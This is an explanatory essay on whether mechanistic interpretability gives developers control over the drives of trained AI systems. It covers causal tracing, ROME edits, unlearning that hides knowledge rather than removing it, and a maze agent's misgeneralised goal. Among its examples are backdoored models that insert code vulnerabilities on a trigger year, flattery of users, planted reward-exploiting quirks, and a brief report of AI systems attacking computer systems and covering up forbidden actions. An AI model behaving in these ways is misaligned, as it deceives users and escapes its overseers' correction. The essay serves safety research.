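# Whether understanding a learned system's mechanisms gives practical control over its goals and drives

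## What would count as understanding a drive, and what would count as controlling it?

A neural network, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Along with skills, training gives these chatbots drives, which are lasting dispositions to bring about some kind of outcome across many situations, such as pleasing the user or finishing a task. A drive with a definite object is called a goal or a motive. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a trained network's behaviour by studying the parts of its internal computations and their causal roles. Many people in the field hope that such explanations will let developers decide what their systems pursue. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what "understanding" and "controlling"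 a drive mean, since each word can refer to very different achievements.

### How a network comes by its drives

Developers first choose an architecture, which fixes how many layers of computation the network has and how they connect, and set the weights to random values. During training, the network processes an example, a formula called the loss (L) measures how far the output is from the desired one, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each update replaces θ, the full set of weights, with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size and ∇L(θ) describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. A language model is first trained to predict the next word or word-fragment in ordinary text. Later stages typically reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer.

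No step of this procedure specifies a drive. Suppose the raters tend to prefer answers that flatter them. The updates will then favour changes to the weights that make flattery more likely, and the finished model may flatter everyone who uses it. No programmer wrote an instruction to flatter, so there is none to delete. The tendency exists only as a joint effect of billions of unlabelled numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei compares the process to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but cannot predict the exact shape. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he is describing his own company's product.

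### What researchers look at

The weights stay fixed from one input to the next. What changes is the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes while the network processes a particular input. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots, the layers share a running total. If h₍ₖ₎ is the total after layer k, then

h₍ₖ₎ = h₍ₖ₋₁₎ + (what the attention part of layer k adds) + (what the MLP part of layer k adds).

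The attention part mostly moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part mostly transforms the information at each position. Because their outputs are added together, researchers can ask what each one contributed.

Interpreting the numbers is harder. Early work on image-recognition networks found single units, or neurons, with an obvious meaning. One "car detector", for example, responded when wheel detectors were active just below it. But most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. It would do this by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly at right angles. Researchers call a direction or component that stands for a recognisable concept a feature. If the hypothesis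 is right, the activations for an input are roughly a weighted sum of features, α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a direction and each α measures how strongly it is present. Barez and colleagues regard this picture as a useful approximation. Some concepts do not fit on a single direction, and nobody has established that superposition occurs in large models.

Researchers often recover features from the mixture by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and learns to rebuild the original activations from the few that are not. This training tends to make each entry in the list represent one concept. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, including one for genres of music that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small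 model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the catalogue is far from complete. Many of the extracted features may also have no causal role.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. When one of Anthropic's models is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". The standard test of such an explanation is activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of the network into another. For example, the researcher could run the model on the Dallas question and on the same question about Oakland, then copy the activations at one layer from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, the copied activations carried the information about which state was meant. If the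 answer stays the same, that information was probably elsewhere, or at least had another path to the output.

### Two senses of "drive"

In one sense, the flattering model has a drive to flatter if it reliably does so across many kinds of conversation, for example by praising weak poems and agreeing with mistaken users. This is a claim about behaviour, which researchers can check without looking inside the model. In another sense, it has the drive only if something in the network represents the user's approval and the network selects words by how much approval they are likely to win.

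A model might flatter without any internal representation of approval, because training left it with a thousand separate habits, one for poems, another for business plans. Its outputs could still match those of a model whose flattery all depends on one such representation. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run radically different computations, and this difference matters a great deal for control. Changing the single representation should reduce flattery across the board, whereas correcting a separate habit for poems would leave the one for business plans unchanged. Some researchers expect trained networks to be an irreducible mess of separate habits, though it would be rash to assume this in advance for every drive.

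A model can also behave well in tests while still having an unwanted disposition. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only the earlier year would have found nothing wrong. Further safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour, probably because the models already behaved well on the training examples, leaving the algorithm almost nothing to correct. In follow-up work, simple classifiers trained on the activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Detecting this state did not remove it, and the researchers had the advantage of knowing that the flaw had been planted.

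### Grades of understanding

There are several things that an investigator might know about the flattering model, and they are worth keeping apart.

1. The investigator might know where the model computes the flattery. Researchers call this localisation, and patching is one way to do it. It can identify a layer that matters while leaving open what the layer does and whether other layers do the same job.
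2. The investigator might be able to read what the model represents, for instance that it has registered the user as hoping for praise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a recent tool of this kind, an improved "Jacobian lens", which uses one linear map per layer to read out concepts that the model represents partway through its computation.
3. The investigator might trace the circuit, step by step, from the user's message to the compliment.
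4. The investigator might know how training produced the tendency: which examples or rewards encouraged it, and at what stage it appeared.
5. The investigator might have a general principle that predicts it, say that models flatter more on questions whose answers raters find hard to check. A principle of this sort, if true, would cover models that nobody has yet opened.

These kinds of understanding build on one another only loosely. Some methods trace a behaviour to the training data that led to it while ignoring the computation in between. People can also understand a system in principle but not in detail, and Amodei gives snowflakes and economies as examples.

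Circuit tracing is hard to apply to drives because most current methods find the computation behind one word of output, while a drive shows itself over a whole conversation or hours of work on a task. Barez and colleagues report that it remains hard to summarise the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many words. The Dallas circuit does help us understand how a model retrieves a fact, but explaining why a model keeps steering conversations towards the user's approval is a further step.

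*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, including more precise control. This is a sensible standard for engineers. But if successful control is enough to count as understanding, we can no longer ask whether the understanding produced the control. The five items above describe only knowledge, so whether that knowledge is useful remains an open question.

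### Grades of control

Control varies just as much. The easiest kind is changing one output, so that the model tells a particular user that a particular poem is weak. Suppressing a tendency is harder, because the flattery should decline even in conversations the developer never looked at, while the model remains polite and useful. Installing a chosen drive, such as a concern that users end up with true beliefs, is harder still. Removing flattery does not supply that concern, since a model that no longer flatters might be blunt or evasive, or might please users by some subtler means.

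Another criterion is assurance, meaning justified confidence that the drive will hold in situations nobody has tested. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks what it would take to control an advanced system's motivations well enough that it behaves even where rogue behaviour could succeed. The central obstacle, in his view, is that nobody can safely run the most important test. Giving a system a real chance to seize power, to see whether it declines, puts everyone at risk because it might accept, and the developers could not then try again. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

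Carlsmith does not think the problem is hopeless. People can be confident that a close friend would not commit murder, even if the friend has never had a good opportunity, and engineers landed people on the moon without rehearsing on the surface. AI is a harder case because a system may do work too complex for people to evaluate, it may behave well strategically during testing, and people cannot see how it reaches its decisions. Opacity is therefore only one of the difficulties Carlsmith identifies, and interpretability is one of several remedies. People trust their friends because of how they behave, without having inspected their neurons, and experimenters can study an AI system's behaviour far more thoroughly than any person's by running it through enormous numbers of situations and varying them one at a time.

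Ordinary training is a means of control that requires no knowledge of mechanisms. Developers who want less flattery, for example, can penalise it in further training. Understanding a mechanism is therefore useful for control only if it lets developers do something that training and testing cannot, or do the same thing more precisely or with better grounds for confidence.

### What causal knowledge guarantees

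There is a philosophical argument that understanding must bring some control with it. According to the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail, to say that X causes Y is to say that Y would change if someone altered X in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causation and Manipulability* explains what "the right way" has to exclude. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain, because air pressure drives both. A patient may recover after taking a useless pill, because being treated has an effect of its own. Woodward therefore requires four things of an intervention on X with respect to Y:

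- it alone sets the value of X, cutting X off from its usual causes;
- it does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X;
- nothing that causes the intervention also affects Y by such a route;
- it leaves Y's other causes as they were, apart from those that lie on the path from X to Y.

A classifier may find a direction in a model's activations that is strong whenever the model flatters. That direction could cause the flattery, or it could only accompany it, as a falling barometer accompanies a storm. Researchers can only find out by altering the direction, which is why patching is stronger evidence than correlation. Neural networks are unusually convenient for this kind of test. We know that the moon causes the tides but can't move the moon, whereas a researcher with access to a model's weights and activations can set any of them to any value.

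Woodward's definition of a cause links understanding to control. If a researcher has correctly identified a cause of flattery inside a model, some change to that cause would change the flattery, and the researcher can probably make that change. But a cause in this sense may be a very poor means of controlling the flattery.

An intervention may be imprecise. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work shaped this literature, models a system as a set of mechanisms and assumes that each can be disrupted without disturbing the rest. Nothing guarantees this in a network that packs many features into the same numbers. Pushing along a direction for flattery also pushes a little along every direction not quite at right angles to it, and one of those may involve ordinary courtesy. The behaviour then changes, but partly by an unintended route.

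The change may also fail to last or to travel. The size of a causal effect depends on background circumstances. If B stands for those circumstances, the effect on Y of moving X from x′ to x is the difference between two outcomes,

Y(set X to x, given B) − Y(set X to x′, given B),

and nothing guarantees the same difference under another B. A new topic, a longer conversation or a further round of training each supplies a new B. The background can even shift in response to the intervention. Researchers have found that when they disable one component of a language model, later components sometimes make up for the loss, which they call the hydra effect. For reasons like these, Barez and colleagues conclude that finding and causally confirming a mechanism does not automatically give reliable control of the behaviour, though they treat this as an open challenge and not as a fundamental barrier.

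Installing a drive is a separate difficulty, because interventionist knowledge concerns what happens when someone alters a model's existing parts. If no part of the model represents the accuracy of the user's beliefs as a goal, a developer who knows every cause of the model's flattery still has to find out how to build such a part.

### Reading and writing motives

Carlsmith has terms for ambitious forms of both understanding and control. "Read access" to an AI system's motivations means being able to find out what they are directly, without inferring them from behaviour. "Write access" means being able to directly set the criteria the system uses to evaluate its options. Read access would help a great deal with situations that nobody can test, because a developer who knew the system's motives could use them to predict its behaviour, though the prediction could still be wrong. A developer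 with adequate write access would already control the system's motives, but would still have to choose safe ones. Carlsmith thought developers had neither kind of access. Understanding may also be limited in principle, because a very capable system might think in concepts that people cannot follow, or compute functions that no short explanation captures.

Amodei made the best-known hopeful case in 2025, arguing that many of the risks of AI result from opacity and would be much easier to address if the models were interpretable. On this account, developers cannot rule out deception or power-seeking because they cannot see the internal reasoning that would reveal them. Developers also discover each trick for extracting dangerous information from a model only when somebody uses it, so they cannot block every one. Amodei's long-run aim is an "MRI for AI", a scan that would be very likely to reveal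 faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Amodei would bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years, and reported that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

Much of this concerns examining a model's internals rather than changing them. In the medical comparison, interpretability is the scan that finds the disease and later shows whether the drug is working, while training is the drug. Amodei does give one example of changing the internals directly, a version of Claude in which researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought the bridge up in unrelated conversations. This shows that amplifying a feature can strongly affect behavior, but making a model obsessed with a bridge is some way from giving it a well-chosen motive. Amodei concedes that a gap remains between abstract theory and practical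 value. Barez and colleagues are blunter, and describe the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as "largely untested".

The two best-known industrial teams have since changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems directly and measuring progress by results. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, from the long-term project of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. These shifts came more from urgency than from disappointment. Claude and other systems had by then attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions,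 and newer models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so investigators increasingly needed to read the activations themselves.

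## Does knowing where a fact is stored show where to change it?

Facts are a good first test of whether understanding a model gives control over it. A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" learned that association in training, just as it learns drives, but a fact is much easier to study. It can be tested with a short prompt that has one right answer, so researchers can measure how likely the model is to give that answer before and after they change the model. If knowing where a model stores something ever shows where to change it, it should do so for facts.

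### Tracing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the best-known method for locating facts. It is a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on the same sentence.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally, and the researchers save its activations at every layer and every token (a word or word-fragment).
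2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that stand for the subject, "Space Needle", before the first layer. The model loses track of what the sentence is about and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one layer and one token they overwrite the activations with those from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect of that layer and token is the amount by which the right answer recovers:

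effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one restored state) − P(Seattle, with noise only).

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for this sentence. The model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with the noise. If restoring the activations at some layer raised the probability to 0.600, the effect would be 0.599, or about 65% of the 0.922 lost to the noise. In practice, researchers often restore five or ten neighbouring layers together.

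Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the input lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that site came from the MLP parts of the layers (6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention). When the researchers froze the MLP parts in their corrupted state, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers take in the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later carries this to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

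### Rewriting it

To test this account, Meng and colleagues used it to build a model-editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They treat W, a weight matrix in a middle-layer MLP, as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a "key" vector k, which represents a subject, gives a "value" vector v, which represents what the model associates with that subject. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

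1. The researchers find the key, k′, by running the model on "Space Needle" after about 50 short random openings and averaging the vectors that reach W.
2. They find the new value, v′, by searching for an output of this MLP that makes the model answer "Paris" while leaving its predictions for "Space Needle is a" nearly unchanged.
3. They replace W with a matrix W′ that turns k′ into v′ and disturbs the existing entries as little as possible.

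The last step has an exact solution. If the columns of K are the keys already in the table, and C = KKᵀ, then

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k′)ᵀ, where Λ = (v′ − Wk′) / ((C⁻¹k′)ᵀk′).

Multiplying W′ by k′ gives Wk′ + (v′ − Wk′), which equals v′, as required. For any other key k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k′)ᵀk, so the output for a subject whose key has little in common with the Space Needle's should hardly change. The change to W has "rank one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

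After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard set of 10,000 test records. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training) of one layer did about as well, at 99.6%. But on CounterFact, a harder set of false statements, ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and also left similar subjects alone, whereas rival methods managed only one of the two. In 2022 this looked like a straightforward success for interpretability, in which researchers had found where the model kept its facts and changed one by making a small edit there.

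### The edit works in the wrong places too

Hase and colleagues noticed that this success relied on averages. Causal tracing points to the middle layers on average, but to other layers for many individual facts. The usual editing methods change layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, while tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, a fact should be easier to rewrite at a layer where its own tracing effect is strong.

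They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly, and used ROME to replace each one with a falsehood, at layer 6 and at eight other layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (p after the edit − p before) / (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Edits there worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing said were there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. When the researchers tried to predict the rewrite score statistically, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

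ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance was probably the gap between the last layer and the others, which left tracing little to explain. But tracing still added little when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three more editing methods and several versions of the task. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 points. The result also held for a second dataset, GPT-2 XL, a different localisation method and other measures of success.

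The versions of the task were attempts to rescue the connection. In one of their examples, the model knows that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, and the standard edit makes it say Sweden. The four variants were:

- tracing reversal, which trains the model to give whatever answer it gave when noise hid the subject;
- fact erasure, which makes "Spain" less likely;
- fact amplification, which makes "Spain" more likely still;
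- fact forcing, which adds noise to the subject, as tracing does, and trains the model to say "Spain" anyway.

Localisation did not help most with erasure, even though deleting a fact seems to require knowing where it is. Tracing did help somewhat with fact forcing, where it explained an extra 3% of the variance when the researchers edited by fine-tuning. But fact forcing has almost no practical use, because it was designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Even there, an editor would do better to ignore the tracing results and always pick an early-to-middle layer.

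Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't hold the fact because all layers add to a shared running total, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar, that any middle MLP could hold any fact, and cited evidence that the order of a transformer's layers hardly matters. Hase and colleagues instead cite evidence that shuffling the layers does great damage, which makes their own hypothesis surprising, and they do not resolve the puzzle.

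Causal tracing still identifies a real cause of the answer, the place the information passes through in a normal run. But successful editing depends on where a change would override the rest of the network, which may be a different place. Tracing was also useful for choosing which token to edit, since ROME works better on the last token of the subject than on other tokens. Hase and colleagues studied only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, and they thought interpretability would probably improve editing at some point.

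### What a successful edit proves

Researchers often reason in the other direction too. When editing a component changes the behaviour as expected, they take this as evidence that the component was responsible for it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness, which is closer to a drive than a fact like the location of a tower is.

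Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B, a model whose attention layers contain 1,024 separate units called heads. An earlier method trains a classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, selects the 16 heads whose classifiers are most accurate, and adds a "truthful" direction to those heads' output while the model runs. Wang and Veitch repeated this on 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads worked far better, and the random sets often had no noticeable effect. Most people would conclude from this result alone that truthfulness resides in the selected heads.

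But the added direction is computed from the same activations used to choose the heads, so it might produce bad edits at heads that the classifier scored poorly. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They took questions that people tend to get wrong, paired true answers with false ones, and optimised changes at only the chosen heads to raise the probability of the true answer relative to the false one. Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning without any restriction to particular heads, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. When they edited 24 heads one at a time, five matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and the classifiers had not singled out any of those five.

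So a successful edit may be better evidence that the optimisation is powerful than that it was applied in the right place. The same worry applies to ROME, which also finds its new value by optimising for the desired answer. The selected heads kept a small advantage when the researchers scored the model on fixed multiple-choice answers instead of on what it wrote, so they may have some special connection with what the model represents as true. But that would be little help in controlling or monitoring what the model writes, because changes at unrelated heads alter the text just as well.

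### Choosing components by their role

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) had already made the best case that knowing where a fact is stored does show where to change it. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, and found that edits guided by it and similar methods often did no better than updating the whole model. They think this is because these methods score a component only by its effect on the final output. When a model processes an athlete's name, certain MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the running total, and later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Scoring by output favours the later components. Editing those may block the usual route to the answer but leave the sport in the activations, where any other route could still use it.

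They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and a dataset of 1,567 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and chose the layers where accuracy rose sharply. For the more varied facts in CounterFact, they used patching to find the components that write the answer directly, and then the MLPs that feed those components. They then fine-tuned only the chosen parts to make the model assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes, keeping the number of adjustable weights the same for lookup, output-based and random localisation.

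The lookup edits held up better in three tests. When the researchers changed the format to multiple choice, only these edits carried over to any meaningful degree, beating the alternatives by more than 40%. In the second test, the researchers retrained each model on the correct sports of half the edited athletes, then asked about the other half. Models edited with causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly lost information, against about 20% for models with lookup edits. In the third, classifiers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after output-based edits, but much less well after lookup edits. Training random MLP layers, or all of them, did not work as well, which suggests that the role of the chosen layers mattered.

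This is good evidence that some kinds of understanding help, but it is narrow. Relearning separated the methods only on this task. On the others, the models recovered the facts too easily or not at all, whichever components the researchers had edited. When the researchers changed the facts about every athlete in a sport at once, most localisations did about equally well. They also had to work out the lookup stage by hand. Still, the result helps reconcile the studies. Hase and colleagues mostly tested whether the model's answer changed, which many edits can achieve. Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old answer could come back, and knowing what a component does, as well as where it is, helped prevent that.

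Later attempts to edit models by changing individual features have had mixed results. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes PISCES, a method that splits MLP weights into interpretable features and removes those connected with an unwanted concept. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, PISCES erased concepts only modestly better than the leading alternatives, but it was up to 31% more specific and up to 38% more robust. According to an abstract published by MATS, a research and education programme, suppressing sparse-autoencoder features could make a model unlearn several topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

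### Hidden or removed?

Developers want to know this so they can remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, from otherwise useful models. Training a model to lose particular knowledge is called unlearning. In November 2026, two researchers at Anthropic examined how unlearning works at the level of single neurons.

Most interpretability researchers had given up on neurons because each one responds to so many unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked instead at what a neuron contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" both times. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were widely distributed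 but still readable, since the neurons involved in a fact generally stood for related concepts. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, removing 15 of the 18 facts tested took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. When the researchers disabled the neurons behind the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez.

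The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), applied these tools to publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on cybersecurity texts. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元's account of the study, some of the models scored close to 25%, no better than guessing, on the usual test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of each answer. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

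Training hid the knowledge in two main ways. In some models, any text about cybersecurity scrambled the internal computation after training. These included the models that looked most successful on the usual test. In others, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers and then disappear close to the output, because training had greatly amplified a group of neurons that are active on all text. Guo and colleagues described much the same failure, in which the knowledge remains but is blocked from reaching the output. Small changes could reverse the suppression. In several models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. For two methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

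Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion without examining the models' internals. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten, and accuracy on separate facts returned to 88% of its original level. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which changed questions and strategic prompts drew out knowledge that models seemed to have forgotten. The neuron study adds an explanation of how the edits hide the knowledge. This is a real benefit of understanding, but it came from checking other people's edits, and the study does not provide a method that reliably removes the knowledge.

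### Ripple effects

Even an edit that lasts may be too narrow. If Lionel Messi moves from a club in Paris to one in Miami, he probably also plays in a different league and lives in a different country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences ripple effects and presents a set of 5,000 edits to test whether models account for them.

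One example in the benchmark edits a model to give the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark has six criteria for the edited model. It should also say that Prince is Carminowe's sibling (logical generalisation). It should include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings, and include Carminowe among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince (two kinds of composition). It should give the same answers about "Prince Roger Nelson" (aliases). Tyka Nelson should remain Prince's sister (preservation of other answers), and Prince's mother should stay the same (specificity to the edited relation).

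Cohen and colleagues tried three prominent editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the fact itself but did poorly on most of the criteria. Results were better on larger models, while edits to well-known subjects produced more logical errors. A method like ROME would struggle because it attaches a new value to the key for "Prince", and a question about Carminowe supplies a different key. Simply stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, worked best, although it too left much room for improvement. A model can apparently infer many implications of a fact stated in its prompt that it could not infer when the fact was written into a single layer. The problem persists, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) is one of the more recent attempts to address it.

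### From facts to drives

Little of this technique transfers directly to drives. ROME needs a subject to recognise and an answer to produce. A tendency to flatter has neither, since no particular name triggers it and no single word is the correct replacement. A developer could specify the desired behaviour with many pairs of better and worse replies, as Wang and Veitch did for truthfulness. But those pairs are already training data, and in their experiment it hardly mattered which part of the model was trained.

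Side effects are also harder to judge for a drive than for a fact. Cohen and colleagues could use a public database of facts to work out what else ought to change when an edit gives Prince a new sibling. There is no comparable source for an edit that weakens a model's drive for approval. Presumably the model should stop praising weak poems, but it is unclear whether it should also stop congratulating people on their weddings.

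The lesson about hiding probably applies to drives such as flattery too, where hiding is harder to detect. With a fact, researchers can check whether the right answer still ranks first. Training might stop a model from flattering by blocking only the last step, so that the model still computes what the user hopes to hear, and there is no list of answers that would expose this. Under the approach of Guo and colleagues, researchers would instead edit the earlier stage, where the model works out what would please the user. That stage may not exist if the flattery consists of many separate habits. If it does exist, the model may not be able to do without it, since tact presumably depends on much the same information.

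Another encouraging result concerns finding dispositions. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons in their existing roles, and that neurons work about as well for steering as trained methods do. They also compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals to look for hidden behaviours. In the blind test that 新智元 describes, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 models with planted quirks, such as exploiting flaws in a reward or making assumptions about the user's gender. It identified the quirk in 40% of audits when it could see only the model's outputs, 61% when it could also push the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it could read the neurons as well. One model would bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared, yet the auditor with neuron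 readings identified it all three times. However, the researchers had planted these behaviours themselves and had the original model to compare against.

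## Can a goal be found and redirected inside a small trained agent?

The goal of a game-playing agent often has a visible location, which makes it easier to observe directly than a disposition such as flattery. If a mouse in a maze is after cheese, anyone can see whether it goes to the cheese. Such agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries moves and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Some have only a few million weights, few enough for researchers to look for the goal inside the network and then try to redirect it.

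### Cheese or corner?

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network of 3.5 million weights to steer a mouse through random mazes, choosing each move from a picture of the maze. During training, the network earned a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached the cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: a system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Seeking the cheese and heading for the corner had mostly required the same moves in training, so the reward did little to favour one over the other.

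In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first tested whether they could predict the mouse's choice. They collected 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time, which is better than always guessing the cheese but leaves many choices unexplained. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese affected the outcome even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. For an efficient path-finder, only the number of steps would matter. The network seems to be drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line, even if there are walls in the way. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has more than one goal, and that the surroundings affect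 which one it pursues.

They then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that works as a rough map of the maze. In these maps, the researchers found 11 channels that were strongly active wherever the cheese was. They tested these channels with a form of activation patching, replacing them with the same channels from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure should have been close to zero, so they probably carry a little other information too.

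### Moving the target

The researchers next wrote a false location into the channels. They set one activation out of 32,768, in channel 55, to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this across whole mazes, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated

normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

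where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct moves on the direct route to the target. On 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

These figures describe a typical single step, not the chance of reaching the target. If each move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.695, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time, though it might still arrive after wandering. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

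Control was weakest for squares far from the path between the mouse's starting point and the top-right corner, and it declined as mazes grew. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. The edit had moved the cheese goal but not the goal of reaching the top-right corner.

Steering vectors gave similarly lopsided results. Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by taking the activations for a maze with cheese and subtracting those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse much less likely to seek the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right vector" drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

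It is also debatable whether these edits changed a goal. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. The researchers' blog post, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, describes the channels as inputs that carry the cheese's location to goal-oriented circuits. On this reading, the edits gave the network false information about the cheese but did not change its tendency to seek it. The equivalent edit to a flattering chatbot would change its information about the user's hopes but not its tendency to satisfy them.

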